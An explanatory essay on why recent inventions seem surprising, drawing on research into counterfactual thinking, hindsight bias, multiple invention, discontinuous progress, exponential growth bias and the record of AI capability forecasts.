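According to Kahneman and Miller's theory, something is more surprising when it is easier to imagine the alternative. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, for example. A 50-year-old lived without one for three decades and can picture today's life without it by remembering an ordinary day in 2005. A 15-year-old has no such day to remember and has to work out what people did instead. The explanation therefore predicts that only the 50-year-old will find the iPhone surprising for this reason, even though it is equally recent for both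 of them. The effect should depend on how old a person was when the technology arrived, as well as on how many years have passed since.

The last step is the weakest. Someone may remember life before a new railway line opened and still never feel that the line might not have come, because they watched workers build it for ten years. They can easily imagine being without the line, but its arrival seems certain because they could see it getting close. It is also unclear how much imagining alternatives affects surprise. Foster and Keane cite experiments by the psychologist David Mandel in which thinking about alternatives affected people's judgments about causes no more than thinking about the facts did. They suggest that such thinking may not always affect surprise either.

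### Technologies from before and after a person's birth

The closest evidence about technology itself comes from *The Golden Age Is Behind Us* (Smiley and Fisher, 2022), which reports four studies with 2,454 adults recruited online. In the first, participants read about an unfamiliar technology said to have been invented either 15 years before or 15 years after they were born. Fisher told Nautilus that the researchers chose aerogel, a real material that few people know much about. Participants judged it more favourably if they thought it was older than they were.

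The other three studies used real technologies, more than 60 according to Fisher. A participant's age when a technology was invented strongly predicted their attitude to it. People who could remember a time before an invention viewed its effect on society much more negatively than people who could not. People were gradually more sceptical the later in their lives a technology arrived. Fisher's explanation is that people accept an older technology as part of how the world works because they never knew a world without it.

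This resembles the first step of the explanation, but Smiley and Fisher measured approval, not surprise. People can approve or disapprove of a technology without being surprised by it. For example, a parent may dislike a new social network that they had expected for years.

The aerogel study also raises a doubt about the role of memory. Participants who had never heard of aerogel could not remember its arrival, and as far as they knew, they had always lived without it, yet the date alone changed their opinion. They may have reasoned that an older material had been used for longer without causing harm, which does not involve imagining alternatives.

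None of these experiments asked people how surprising they found technologies of different ages, so the explanation is an inference from related findings. Researchers could easily adapt Smiley and Fisher's method to test it. They could describe an unfamiliar device, vary both the date of its invention and whether experts had expected it soon, and ask people how surprising the invention was. If surprise depends only on broken expectations, only the experts' forecasts should affect the answers. If the date also had an effect, a second study could use familiar technologies and compare people who remember life without them with people who don't.

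### Why hindsight works the other way

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after it has happened than it was before. It should make inventions less surprising, because once people know something has arrived, they feel it was bound to.

*Hindsight bias*, an essay on the website GreaterWrong, describes an experiment in which students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the chances of four outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate. The researchers told each of four groups that one of these outcomes had happened and told a fifth group nothing about the outcome. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports that people judged an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, even when it had not.

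Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's famous experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three attempts, two of which failed. The successful one had 890 participants. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* reports that the same researchers also replicated a related experiment from 1977 with 608 people.

Hindsight bias doesn't always occur, so some inventions remain surprising. Foster and Keane's review of the research suggests that it depends on whether people find an explanation. An unexpected event prompts them to look for its causes. If they find a convincing account, the event begins to seem inevitable, sometimes even more so because it surprised them at first. If they don't, they remain surprised and show little hindsight bias.

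Suppose a company starts selling a phone battery that lasts a month. If reporters explain that it uses a material laboratories had been improving for twenty years, hindsight bias may soon make buyers feel that such a battery was inevitable, even though they still remember charging their phones every night. If the company keeps its method secret, the battery should stay surprising for longer.

Hindsight bias should usually get stronger as a technology ages. Textbooks and documentaries come to provide a tidy story of how the technology came about, and fewer living people remember life without it. Both changes make it less surprising, so a finding that old technologies surprise people less would not show which change was responsible.

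Because of hindsight bias, people who now think a technology was bound to come may misremember how far off it once seemed. This is another reason to rely on forecasts from the time instead.

People's other beliefs also affect whether they think history could have gone differently. Tetlock (1998) found that experts tended to reject the idea that it almost had when this threatened their preferred view of the past, but readily accepted it when it rescued one of their own forecasts. Someone who believes that technology advances by its own momentum may therefore deny that the aeroplane could easily have come much later, while a forecaster who had predicted a later arrival may insist that it nearly happened that way.

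## When is recent arrival a good reason for surprise?

People amazed by a new invention may be amazed that we have it today, that it came when it did, or that it came so fast. These reactions feel much the same, but the possible reasons for them differ. Having the invention today is surprising if we could easily still be without it. Its date is surprising if informed people had forecast a different one. The speed of its arrival is surprising if the field had been improving much more slowly until then.

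Suppose a railway tunnel opened last month, on schedule. A strike or a flood could easily have delayed it, so it is slightly lucky that trains are running through it today. But everyone had known the opening date for years, and the crew dug no faster than usual.

### Could we easily be without it today?

People can easily imagine a recent event not having happened, and with inventions they are partly right. Suppose that accidents, such as an inventor's illness or a lost investor, could have made an invention arrive earlier or later, and that its possible dates form a bell curve around the actual date with a standard deviation of 10 years. The invention would then arrive within 10 years of its actual date in about two-thirds of alternative histories.

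If the invention arrived 2 years ago, a delay of more than 2 years would leave us without it today, and that happens in about 42% of the alternative histories. If it arrived 30 years ago, the delay would have to exceed 30 years, which happens in about 0.1% of them. The table shows how the chance of not having the invention today depends on its age and the standard deviation.

| Time since arrival | Standard deviation of 3 years | Standard deviation of 10 years | Standard deviation of 30 years |
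|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 42% | 47% |
| 10 years | 0.04% | 16% | 37% |
| 30 years | Almost 0 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 100 years | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.04% |

The recent arrival of an invention is therefore a good reason to be surprised that we have it today. This surprise should fade as the invention ages, even though how it came to exist hasn't changed.

The calculation assumes that the actual date was typical. If the invention came 10 years earlier than in the average history, the chance that we would now be without it rises from 42% to 79% for the two-year-old invention, and from 0.1% to 2% for the thirty-year-old one. The standard deviation matters even more, and its value of 10 years was only a guess.

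### How far can chance move an invention's date?

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray got to the patent office. If Bell had been ill that week, the telephone would hardly have come any later. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter 2025) lists other cases, including the integrated circuit (Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce) and the jet engine (Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle).

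*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. Examples quoted by Kelly (2010) include the steamboat, which had five claimants, and the electric railway, which had at least six. Ogburn and Thomas, both sociologists, suggested that the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. The sociologist Robert Merton took up the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). On this view, a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

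A list of multiple discoveries can't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. For *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy looked for studies that counted both kinds. Structural biologists submit almost all their protein models to a shared database before publication, and more than one team had worked on 2.9% of the proteins there. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. The figure for patents is much lower. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office used to rule on who had invented it first. It made only 1,329 such rulings between 1998 and 2014, about one for every 5,000 successful applications.

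Clancy calculates that if other researchers have a 2–3% chance of making a discovery in any given year, there is a 54–67% chance that none of them will make it in the next 20 years. The Cold War provides a real example. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know the answer. He then learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

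These results mostly concern ordinary ideas, so they are compatible with the telephone race. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and much less common for the rest. Several inventors were trying to send speech along a wire because success would obviously be valuable, whereas an obscure protein may interest only one laboratory. Inventions that amaze the public are usually big, so they are more likely to have had a second inventor close behind. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley adds that when an invention truly has only one inventor, the reason is often an accident or a failed experiment. Chance should therefore have more influence over when those inventions arrive.

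Even a close race doesn't prove that an invention had to come at about that time, because the same event can delay all the competitors. The Daily Mail offered a large prize for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic but suspended it during the First World War. According to Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a group of teams got ready to fly after the war, and John Alcock and Arthur Brown succeeded in 1919. A longer war would have delayed every team. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kelly counts 23 inventors of light bulbs before Edison but concedes that proving inevitability convincingly would require running history again.

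Inventions that came long after they were feasible also suggest that invention dates can vary widely. According to extracts from Potter's essay in (Roughly) Daily, he asked the AI model Claude to estimate two dates for each of 166 major inventions: the earliest at which it was plausible and the earliest at which it would have been straightforward. For 90% of the inventions, the straightforward date was no more than 50 years before the actual one. But 30 inventions came more than a century after they became plausible, and eight came more than a thousand years after. Some of these, such as the safety pin, would apparently have been useful much earlier if anyone had thought of them.

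The gap between when an invention becomes possible and when someone makes it has shrunk. Of the 60 inventions made after 1900, three-quarters came within 10 years of the date they became straightforward, and only one came more than a century after it became plausible. Potter warns that these dates are an AI's best guesses. The list also can't include things that have been feasible for a century but haven't been invented yet, so the true waits may be longer.

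Some long gaps before an invention have causes other than chance. In Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford argues that we should count the delay only from when an invention is both technically possible and worth paying for. Flag signalling between ships was of little use until sailors had telescopes to make out the flags, even though it seems like an idea anyone could have had in antiquity. Once an invention is possible and worth paying for, someone still has to have the idea, find the time and money, and work through the failures. Crawford considers it normal for this to take years today, several decades in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and centuries before that.

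A standard deviation of about 10 years is therefore a reasonable guess for a major modern invention, though nobody has measured it. For an eighteenth-century invention, 30 years may be closer. If so, this kind of surprise wears off sooner when progress is faster. Under these guesses, the chance that an invention from 1750 could have still been missing in 1780 was 16%, but for an invention that is 30 years old today, the chance that it could still be missing is only 0.1%.

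### Did it come sooner than people expected?

Whether an invention's date is surprising depends on what people forecast beforehand. The best-known such forecast is Wilbur Wright's. In a November 1908 speech in Paris, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he admitted that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for 50 years. The brothers were flying two years later, and Wright said the shock had kept him from making any predictions since.

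Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence*, argues from such cases. His other main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. Three years later, Fermi oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks that when people call a technology fifty years away, they often mean only that they can't see how to build it, which feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

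Yudkowsky adds that most people are in a worse position than Wright or Fermi. A technology arrives when the best-informed team in the world can build it, but nearly everyone else judges how far away it is by what they know themselves. Fermi was no longer sceptical three months before his reactor worked, because by then he could see how to build it. Physicists outside the project could have still thought it was decades away while the reactor was running in a Chicago squash court. Yudkowsky wants to persuade people to prepare for human-level AI without waiting for a clear sign that it is close.

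The Wright example is weaker than it looks, partly because every version of the remark was recalled after the brothers had flown, and the versions differ. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes an account in which Wilbur says he predicted that flight would not come "within our lifetime", and notes that Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur was also discouraged when he made the forecast, because their new glider had produced far too little lift that summer. The following winter, according to *The Beginning of Human Flight*, the brothers became convinced that the published tables they had relied on were wrong, and tested more than a hundred wing surfaces in a small wind tunnel. They learned so much between the forecast and the flight that the example doesn't show flight still felt fifty years away to them in 1903, though it may well have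 felt that way to people who didn't know about the tests.

A bigger problem is how people choose such examples. They repeat Wright's forecast because it was so wrong. Nobody collects the forecasts of people who said in 1850 that flight was at least fifty years away, although they were right. Wright testified in 1909, in a passage quoted by Smithsonian Education's *The Wright Brothers*, that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility". For centuries, anyone who predicted that flight would not come soon was right. Yudkowsky accepts that confident forecasts of "fifty years" often come true.

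Some predictions have also been too optimistic. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, written in January 1908, Wright stood by a forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He pointed out that two years had passed since three aviation enthusiasts in France predicted that someone there would surpass the brothers' feats within three months. Ten months after the letter, he told his Paris audience that he had given up prediction. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complains that extraordinary hype is far more common than extraordinary technology.

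To test Yudkowsky's claim, we would have to know how often experts say "decades away" at different distances from an invention. Suppose they say it in 90% of the years when the invention is decades away. If they also say it in 90% of the years just before it arrives, their saying it is no evidence of a long wait. If they say it in only 10% of those last years, hearing it multiplies the odds of a long wait by nine. The examples of Wright and Fermi show that the percentage for the last years is above zero, but Yudkowsky gives no data on whether it is closer to 10% or 90%.

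Even perfect forecasters would sometimes look as foolish as Wright. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagines rolling a 20-sided die until it lands on 1. Before every roll, including the one that lands on 1, the expected number of rolls left is 20. Similarly, if an invention has a 2% chance of arriving each year, its expected wait is always 50 years, but there is a 4% chance that it will arrive within two. Among 25 such inventions, one on average would arrive within two years of a perfect forecaster saying 50, and people would remember that one. This defence doesn't quite fit Wright's remark, since he said that people would *not* fly for 50 years, which is a much stronger claim than an expected wait of 50 years.

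### Did it come faster than the earlier trend?

An invention can beat every forecast without any sudden progress if the forecasters weren't following the trend. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looks for real jumps and measures each one by how many years of past progress it skipped. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and is now 800. It has gained 100 years' worth of progress in five years, which is a jump of 95 years.

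The group examined 38 technological trends, or 37 by the count at the start of Grace's summary. It found ten events that produced clear jumps of more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less clear jumps. The table lists some of the large jumps and two famous developments that did not produce one.

| Development | Measure | Years of progress skipped |
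|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |
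| Penicillin, 1940s | US deaths from syphilis | No jump above 10 |
| Chess programs, 1984–2018 | Rating of the best program | No jump above 10 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large and clear jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The data are also patchy, and deciding whether a jump was clear took judgment.

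People's astonishment at an invention is a poor guide to whether it made a jump. Penicillin was much less unpleasant than earlier treatments for syphilis, but it doesn't seem to have been much more effective than those treatments were for patients who took them, and deaths were already falling fast before it came into wide use. People celebrated the first Atlantic telegraph cable in the streets. It did make a huge jump, but only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

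A large jump in one measure can also come from gradual progress in another. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes didn't have the range to cross until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of improvement in aeroplanes showed up in the record for Atlantic crossings all at once. People who followed only those crossings had good reason to be astonished, while people who had followed the speed and range of aeroplanes had much less.

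The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. It came about 400 years earlier than expected from a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years early when compared with the roughly hyperbolic growth of British warships. An observer who overlooks strong acceleration will mistake its later stages for a sudden jump.

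Jumps also look enormous when earlier progress was very slow. The record height for structures took seven thousand years to rise from 5 metres to 13. At that rate, it would have taken tens of thousands more years to reach the 62.5 metres of the Pyramid of Djoser, although the pyramid was only about 50 metres taller than the previous record holder.

### What surprise reveals about the pace of progress

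Surprise at having an invention today tells us almost nothing about the pace of invention. Suppose that people make one major invention every year, without any acceleration, and that chance could have moved each date by the same 10 years as before. If we add up the chances for inventions of every age, an alternative present would lack, on average, about four inventions that we have. Someone in 1800 or 1900 could have said the same about four inventions of their own time. The number does depend on the pace, since it would be about eight if people made two inventions a year. But to use it as evidence, we would have to count inventions over time, and that count would already show the pace.

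We learn more when an invention arrives before its forecast date, but mainly about the forecast. One early arrival could be luck. If a group of experts forecast many technologies and most of them came early, progress was probably faster than the experts believed, but not necessarily accelerating. For example, experts who expect a technology to improve by 5% a year will predict that its performance takes about 14 years to double. If it has always improved by 10% a year, the doubling will take about seven, and they will keep being surprised even though the rate is constant.

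A clear break from a measured trend is the best reason to expect faster progress. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of improvement, and that in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that someone should check, and some jumps were not followed by faster progress. Nobody built anything taller than the great pyramids for nearly four thousand years, or a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty.

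A jump in one measure doesn't mean that technology as a whole is speeding up. If technology were speeding up, we might expect jumps to become more common, but Grace found no obvious increase in their frequency since 1800. Of the nine events since 1900 that produced clear jumps of more than ten years' progress, seven had happened by 1960.

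## How well do people foresee progress that compounds?

Experiments suggest that most people underestimate steady rates of progress, and forecasters who do so will keep being surprised. This is odd, because many people also say that technology is speeding up. Someone may believe that change keeps getting faster and still predict how good batteries will be in ten years by adding the improvement of the last ten. That prediction assumes that batteries improve by the same amount every decade, which isn't acceleration even in the weak sense. Kurzweil calls this the "intuitive linear" view in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *Gates’ Law*.

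People can believe that technological progress accelerates and still underestimate it, because the belief is about technology in general and involves no figures, while their guess extends a few recent figures. The tendency to underestimate a quantity that compounds, often by extending it in a straight line, is called exponential growth bias.

The bias causes little error over short periods. If a technology improves by 10% a year, a forecast that keeps adding the first year's gain will be 7% too low after five years, 23% too low after ten and 77% too low after thirty. Forecasters who check their guesses only a year or two later may never notice the flaw in their method.

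### Guessing the next number

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria gave people an index of air pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict its value five years after the last one. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 if the pattern continued. In experiments like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Telling them about exponential growth beforehand didn't help.

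Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, use a formula to describe how people continue a growing series. If the series multiplies by e^b each year, people continue it as if it multiplied by αe^(βb), where β is the share of the growth they take into account and α is a constant that partly makes up for the rest. For most people, β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

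In the pollution series, b is 1. With a β of 0.2 and an α of 1, people continue the series at 22% a year instead of 172% and predict about 400. With an α of 1.1, they predict about 650. Extending a straight line through the last two values gives 613, so the typical answer was about as far off as that.

A longer record doesn't seem to help people extrapolate exponential growth. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* attributes the error to people picking a growth rate that is much too low and then applying it consistently.

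Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, found serious flaws in the 1975 study, which researchers still cite often. Wagenaar and Sagaria gave the correct answer as 25,000 instead of 22,026, an error far too small to explain answers that were ten times too low. More seriously, they assumed without saying so that pollution would keep growing exponentially. Participants who expected a government to step in before pollution rose 150-fold had a good reason to answer low, but the study would have counted their answers as mistakes.

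Later experiments avoid this problem by telling people to assume that the trend continues. In one of these, Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series that shrank by a constant percentage, such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which reaches 3 five years later. The students did much better than people had with rising series. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students gave roughly correct answers. Most of the change in a shrinking series has already happened by the last number shown, and nobody can guess below zero.

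Forecasters can often describe the same progress as either growth or decline. For example, computing power per dollar doubles whenever the price of a calculation halves. The experiment suggests that they will predict the falling price more accurately. But when prices are small, large proportional changes can be hard to see. On a graph that starts at 22,026, predictions of 148 and 3 both look like zero, though 148 is about fifty times as large.

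### Growth rates and doubling times

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. In March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about the exponential spread of the coronavirus, Schonger and Sele (2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*) tested 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities, in subjects such as law, medicine and architecture. Participants estimated, without a calculator, how many infections a country with 974 would have in 30 days. Half were given the daily growth rate, and the other half the equivalent doubling time. They also estimated how many infections the country would avoid by slowing the spread from a faster rate to a slower one.

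| Question | Correct answer | Median answer, given growth rates | Median answer, given doubling times | Share too low, given growth rates | Share too low, given doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections at 9% a day (doubling every 8 days) | About 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 65% | 41% |
| Infections at 26% a day (doubling every 3 days) | About 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 | 90% | 67% |
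| Infections avoided by slowing from 26% to 9% | About 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 | 94% | 87% |

Doubling times probably help because they let people do the calculation in their heads. Thirty days contain ten doublings of three days each, and ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. If the same growth is given as 26% a day, the calculation requires multiplying 1.26 by itself thirty times, which few people can do. Schonger and Sele recommend the rule of 72, which gives the approximate doubling time as 72 divided by the percentage growth rate. A technology that improves by 9% a year therefore doubles in about eight years.

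Students did worst on the question about slowing the spread, even though the correct answer was just the difference between the answers to the other two questions. Most gave a figure lower than the difference between their own estimates. Technology forecasters face a similar problem when they are unsure of a growth rate. Over thirty years, a technology that improves by 10% a year becomes 17 times as good, and one that improves by 20% a year becomes 237 times as good. Anyone who assumes that doubling the rate roughly doubles the result will badly underestimate how uncertain the forecast is.

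Knowing about the bias doesn't eliminate it. More than 80% of Schonger and Sele's students thought that most other participants had guessed too low, but people seem less critical of their own guesses. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their own answers.

People can mistake exponential growth for linear growth even when it has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in almost a straight line, and they underestimated the growth over that period by 45.7%. A short instruction reduced the error. Graphs with a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth is a straight line, can also help. The 122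 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* made their largest underestimates when they saw an advanced epidemic on a linear scale.

### When it makes sense to expect a slowdown

These experiments specify a constant growth rate, but forecasters outside the laboratory have to decide whether the rate will stay the same. Schonger and Sele point out that most growth of this kind eventually meets a limit, so an S-shaped curve may be a better model for the long run. A disease, for example, runs out of people to infect.

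The table shows an imaginary technology whose level can never exceed 1,000. Over the last three periods it went from 27 to 53 to 100, which looks like steady doubling. One forecaster expects it to keep growing by the latest percentage, and another expects it to keep growing by the latest absolute amount.

| Periods from now | Actual level | Forecast from the latest percentage gain | Forecast from the latest amount gained |
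|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | 190 | 147 |
| 2 | 308 | 361 | 195 |
| 3 | 471 | 686 | 242 |
| 5 | 780 | 2,476 | 337 |

The exponential forecast is more accurate for the first two periods. After three, both forecasts are wrong by nearly half, and after five, the linear forecast is more accurate. Always extending growth in a straight line would do badly in Wagenaar's experiments, but it would have predicted population better than von Foerster's curve, which reaches infinity in 2026.

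People also have everyday experience of progress that slows down, such as learning the piano. Zhang, McDougle and Leonard (2025) found that people anticipate the general shape of skill development fairly well, expecting fast gains at first and smaller ones later. If people think of a technology as a kind of learner, they will expect its progress to slow as well.

But an industry, unlike a pianist, can hire more researchers or switch to a new kind of machine, and Farmer and Lafond's cost records show how long steady percentage gains can last. Forecasters can therefore reasonably expect a slowdown when they can name the limit and estimate how far away it is. Otherwise, a constant percentage rate of improvement is usually the better guess for cost or performance over the next ten years or so.

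### AI forecasts that were too slow

In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted how well AI models would do on several benchmarks, or standard tests. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 to be 57.1%, but it was 67.5%. Their forecast was much further off for MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model had scored 6.9%. They expected 12.7%, but the result was 50.3%, close to what they had expected for 2025.

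The MATH forecast doesn't look like exponential growth bias. The forecasters expected the score to almost double in a year, which isn't a cautious straight-line projection, but the score rose sevenfold. Luck also played a part, because the record came from a single model, Minerva, which Google announced at the very end of the contest's first year. If Google had published a week later, the forecasts would have looked much better. Scores out of 100 also can't compound for long, so a forecaster could get them wrong without misunderstanding compound growth.

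In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger test, a tournament with 169 participants. About half were experts in subjects such as AI, and the rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had also thought it fairly unlikely that models would score as high as they did on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks and a test of reading long texts.

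These results are less independent than they look. Language models got better at all four tasks for many of the same reasons, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four. The tournament is therefore good evidence that forecasters missed one very important development, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate progress.

### AI forecasts that were too fast

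Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. This fits the MATH and Olympiad results, but there are also many cases where progress was slower than expected. In Steinhardt's contest, for example, forecasters expected models to recognise 70.4% of a set of images subtly altered to fool them, and the best model managed 66.4%.

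In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997.

Driverless cars are the best-known product to arrive late. A race in 2007 made them look close, and in 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Tesla had none in service by the end of 2020. Sixteen years after the race, Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* observed that driverless cars were late "despite astounding progress". They had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, but each problem engineers solved got the cars far enough to meet new ones, such as fire hoses and windblown rubbish. One car drove into wet concrete, and pedestrians disabled others by putting traffic cones on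 their bonnets. Waymo has since opened paid driverless services in several American cities, while its competitor Cruise gave up on robotaxis in 2024.

Compounding progress can arrive later than people expect if they misjudge how much improvement is still needed. Suppose a self-driving car needs human help once every 1,000 miles, and a company can't sell it until it needs help only once every million miles. If the distance between interventions doubles every year, the company needs about ten years. In each of those years, someone can point to the doubling as a sign that the car is nearly ready.

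Forecasts about jobs have a similar problem. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, AI helps read many kinds of scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, which tests of scan reading don't measure.

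The table compares forecasts of the same kind with each other.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: MMLU, mid-2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Benchmark: MATH, mid-2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Much too slow |
| Benchmark: altered images, mid-2022 | 70.4% | 66.4% | Slightly too fast |
| Contest: Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% to 8.6% chance | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
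| Contest: chess champion | By 1968 | 1997 | Much too fast |
| Product: Tesla robotaxis | Over a million in 2020 | None in 2020 | Much too fast |
| Jobs: radiologists | Replaceable by 2021–2026 | Still in work | Too fast |

In recent years, AI models' test results have tended to improve faster than forecast, while products and jobs have tended to change more slowly than famous forecasts predicted. A model needs to succeed only once on a fixed set of questions for a test result to count, but a product has to work almost every time for people who use it in ways nobody planned.

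Who makes the forecast matters too. Steinhardt's forecasters could win money for being accurate. Musk was selling cars, and people remember his forecast because it was so wrong, just as they remember Wilbur Wright's. A fair comparison would need forecasts about products and jobs from people with no stake in them, recorded in advance with clear criteria. Far fewer such forecasts exist for products and jobs than for benchmarks.

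Vague forecasts are hard to score. Second Thoughts, an essay about forecasts that predicted progress too early, quotes a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that human-level AI "could happen in two or three years". Those years have passed, and people still disagree about whether AI has reached human level. The essay expected human-level AI to take decades, partly because language models had succeeded mainly at tasks a person could plausibly finish in a few minutes, in a single pass. It expected too little from the models of its time, since by late 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

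### What experts and the public expect now

Current expectations about AI differ enormously, partly because forecasters are asked different questions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

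*The AI expectations gap* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that 91% of the Anthropic employees who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults.

These people's forecasts could all be consistent, because the two milestones are very different. A Nobel-level discovery requires AI to excel in only one field, while the Institute's test requires it to excel in every field, including its weakest. Someone could reasonably expect the first by 2030 and the second around 2050.

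The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public is more revealing, because both groups answered the same question and largely agreed on what AI could already do. They disagreed mostly about how fast it would improve, which is what we would expect if the public extended recent progress in a straight line and the staff expected it to compound. But the staff may also know about unreleased models, people who expect fast progress are more likely to apply for jobs at an AI company, and employees benefit financially if investors share their optimism. We can't separate these causes using the survey.

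The Swedish public is even more doubtful about a broad milestone, machines that can do all types of jobs as well as people. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 people conducted between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% thought that AI would ever lead to such machines, and most of those who did expected it to take more than twenty years. By contrast, 82.6% expected major medical breakthroughs, typically within six to ten years.

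More respondents expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do every job. These answers may contradict each other, or respondents may have thought that an AI could outwit humanity without being able to do manual jobs such as plumbing. About 40% expected a major rise in unemployment, so many people foresaw large effects without expecting AI to match humans at everything.

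Users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected much faster progress, with a median prediction of 2031 for artificial general intelligence, according to Fors Connolly and colleagues. But these users had chosen to take up forecasting and were answering a different question, so the gap is weak evidence about whether ordinary Swedes underestimate compound growth. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict the same measured quantity over one, five and ten years. If people underestimate compounding, their errors should grow quickly with the length of the forecast.

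### Does Amara's law fit the record?

Amara's law, a well-known saying, holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, which seems to explain why some forecasts are too fast and others too slow. According to Farnam Street, the most likely source is Roy Amara, a Stanford computer scientist who said something like it to colleagues in the 1960s. Bill Gates made a similar remark about what people can achieve in one year and in ten.

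Farnam Street explains the law by saying that progress is exponential and people expect it to be linear. This accounts for only half of the law, because a forecast that extends a technology's recent gains in a straight line will be too low at every date, including the early ones.

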